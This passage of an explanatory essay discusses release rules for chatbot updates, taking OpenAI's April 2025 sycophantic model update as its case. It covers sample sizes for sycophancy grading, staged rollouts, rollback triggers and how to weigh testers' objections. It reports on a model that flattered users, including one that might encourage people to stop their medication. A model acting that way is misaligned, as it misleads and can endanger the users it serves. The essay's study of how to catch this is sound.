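In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give testers' doubts about HH when it already knew that users liked it. A release rule written before the results are in settles most of that question. It specifies the main metric and the smallest gain worth having, the guardrails and their margins, who can block the launch, the stages of the rollout, and the conditions for reversing it.

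Suppose a grader labels 10% of the current model's answers as sycophantic, and the developer will tolerate an increase of less than 2 percentage points. If the candidate is no worse than the current model, grading about 4,700 answers from each gives it a 90% chance of passing. With only 1,000 answers from each, the 95% interval would extend 2.6 points to either side, and an equally good candidate would fail about two times in three. With 4,700, the rule could work as follows:

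| Measured increase | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | −0.9 to +1.5 | Continue |
| 1.5 points | +0.3 to +2.7 | Hold, and grade more answers |
| 4.0 points | +2.7 to +5.3 | Stop |

Comparing the candidate with a fixed older model matters here too, because one exactly as sycophantic as GG would pass a comparison with GG alone.

At least one of the people who can block a launch should be responsible for the model's behaviour and have no growth target. If a more senior manager overrules that person, the manager should sign a written explanation. This wouldn't prevent every bad decision, but the company would know afterwards who made the decision and why.

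The next protection is a staged rollout. OpenAI went from a small test to all of ChatGPT's users in two days. Suppose one user in 10,000 would send a complaint about flattery within two days of getting the new model. A trial with 5,000 users would produce 0.5 complaints on average, so there may well be none. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a first stage with 1% of them would have produced about 500 complaints. The developer can compare that number with the complaints from an equally large random group on the old model, since every model draws some complaints.

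Even a 1% rollout would have given HH to 5 million people, so staging is no substitute for testing offline first. Staging also delays good updates. If the new model spends a week at 1% and another at 10%, most users wait two weeks for an improvement, but that is a minor drawback for a change to a chatbot's personality. Reverting is also easier while the old model still serves most of the traffic.

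The rule should state what triggers a rollback, such as a sycophancy rate in live answers clearly above the margin, and which model will take over. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the rollout, but the previous version had a similar fault and the one before that was worse at coding. A developer can avoid this choice by keeping ready a recent model that has passed all the current guardrails. If there isn't one, a new system prompt can help while engineers retrain the model without the faulty reward, but OpenAI notes that system prompts have a more limited effect than post-training.

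### When testers disagree with the data

Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agreed and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. But this carries a risk, because A/B tests protect companies from their experts' confident mistakes. Engineers at the web companies overrated most of their ideas and underrated some of the best, such as Bing's longer ad headlines.

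The April update is also a biased example. It became famous because the testers were right. Outsiders don't know how often OpenAI's testers have disliked a model that turned out to be fine, so they can't judge how far to trust the testers.

Suppose a company prepares 50 updates, and five of them have a serious fault that the metrics miss. Testers object to three of the faulty updates and nine of the 45 good ones. If the company treats every objection as a veto, it blocks three bad updates and nine good ones. This policy is worthwhile only if releasing a bad update does more than three times as much harm as blocking a good one. Releasing a model that encourages people to stop taking their medication surely does that much harm, but releasing one whose jokes some of the staff dislike probably doesn't.

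The company can do better by treating an objection as a reason to run another test. The testers describe the fault precisely enough for a grader to count it. The company then compares how often the fault appears in the old and new models' responses to replayed conversations, with a deadline of perhaps a week. If the test confirms all three real faults and wrongly confirms one of the nine false alarms, the company loses one good update instead of nine.

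Some objections will remain unresolved because the testers can't define what bothers them or because the result is unclear. The company should then decide based on the potential harm. If the testers suspect that the model could endanger people, the company should hold it back and keep investigating. If they only find its manner irritating, the company can release it to 1% of users and watch for the same complaint. It should also record every objection and what came of it, so that after a few dozen launches it can estimate how often its testers are right.
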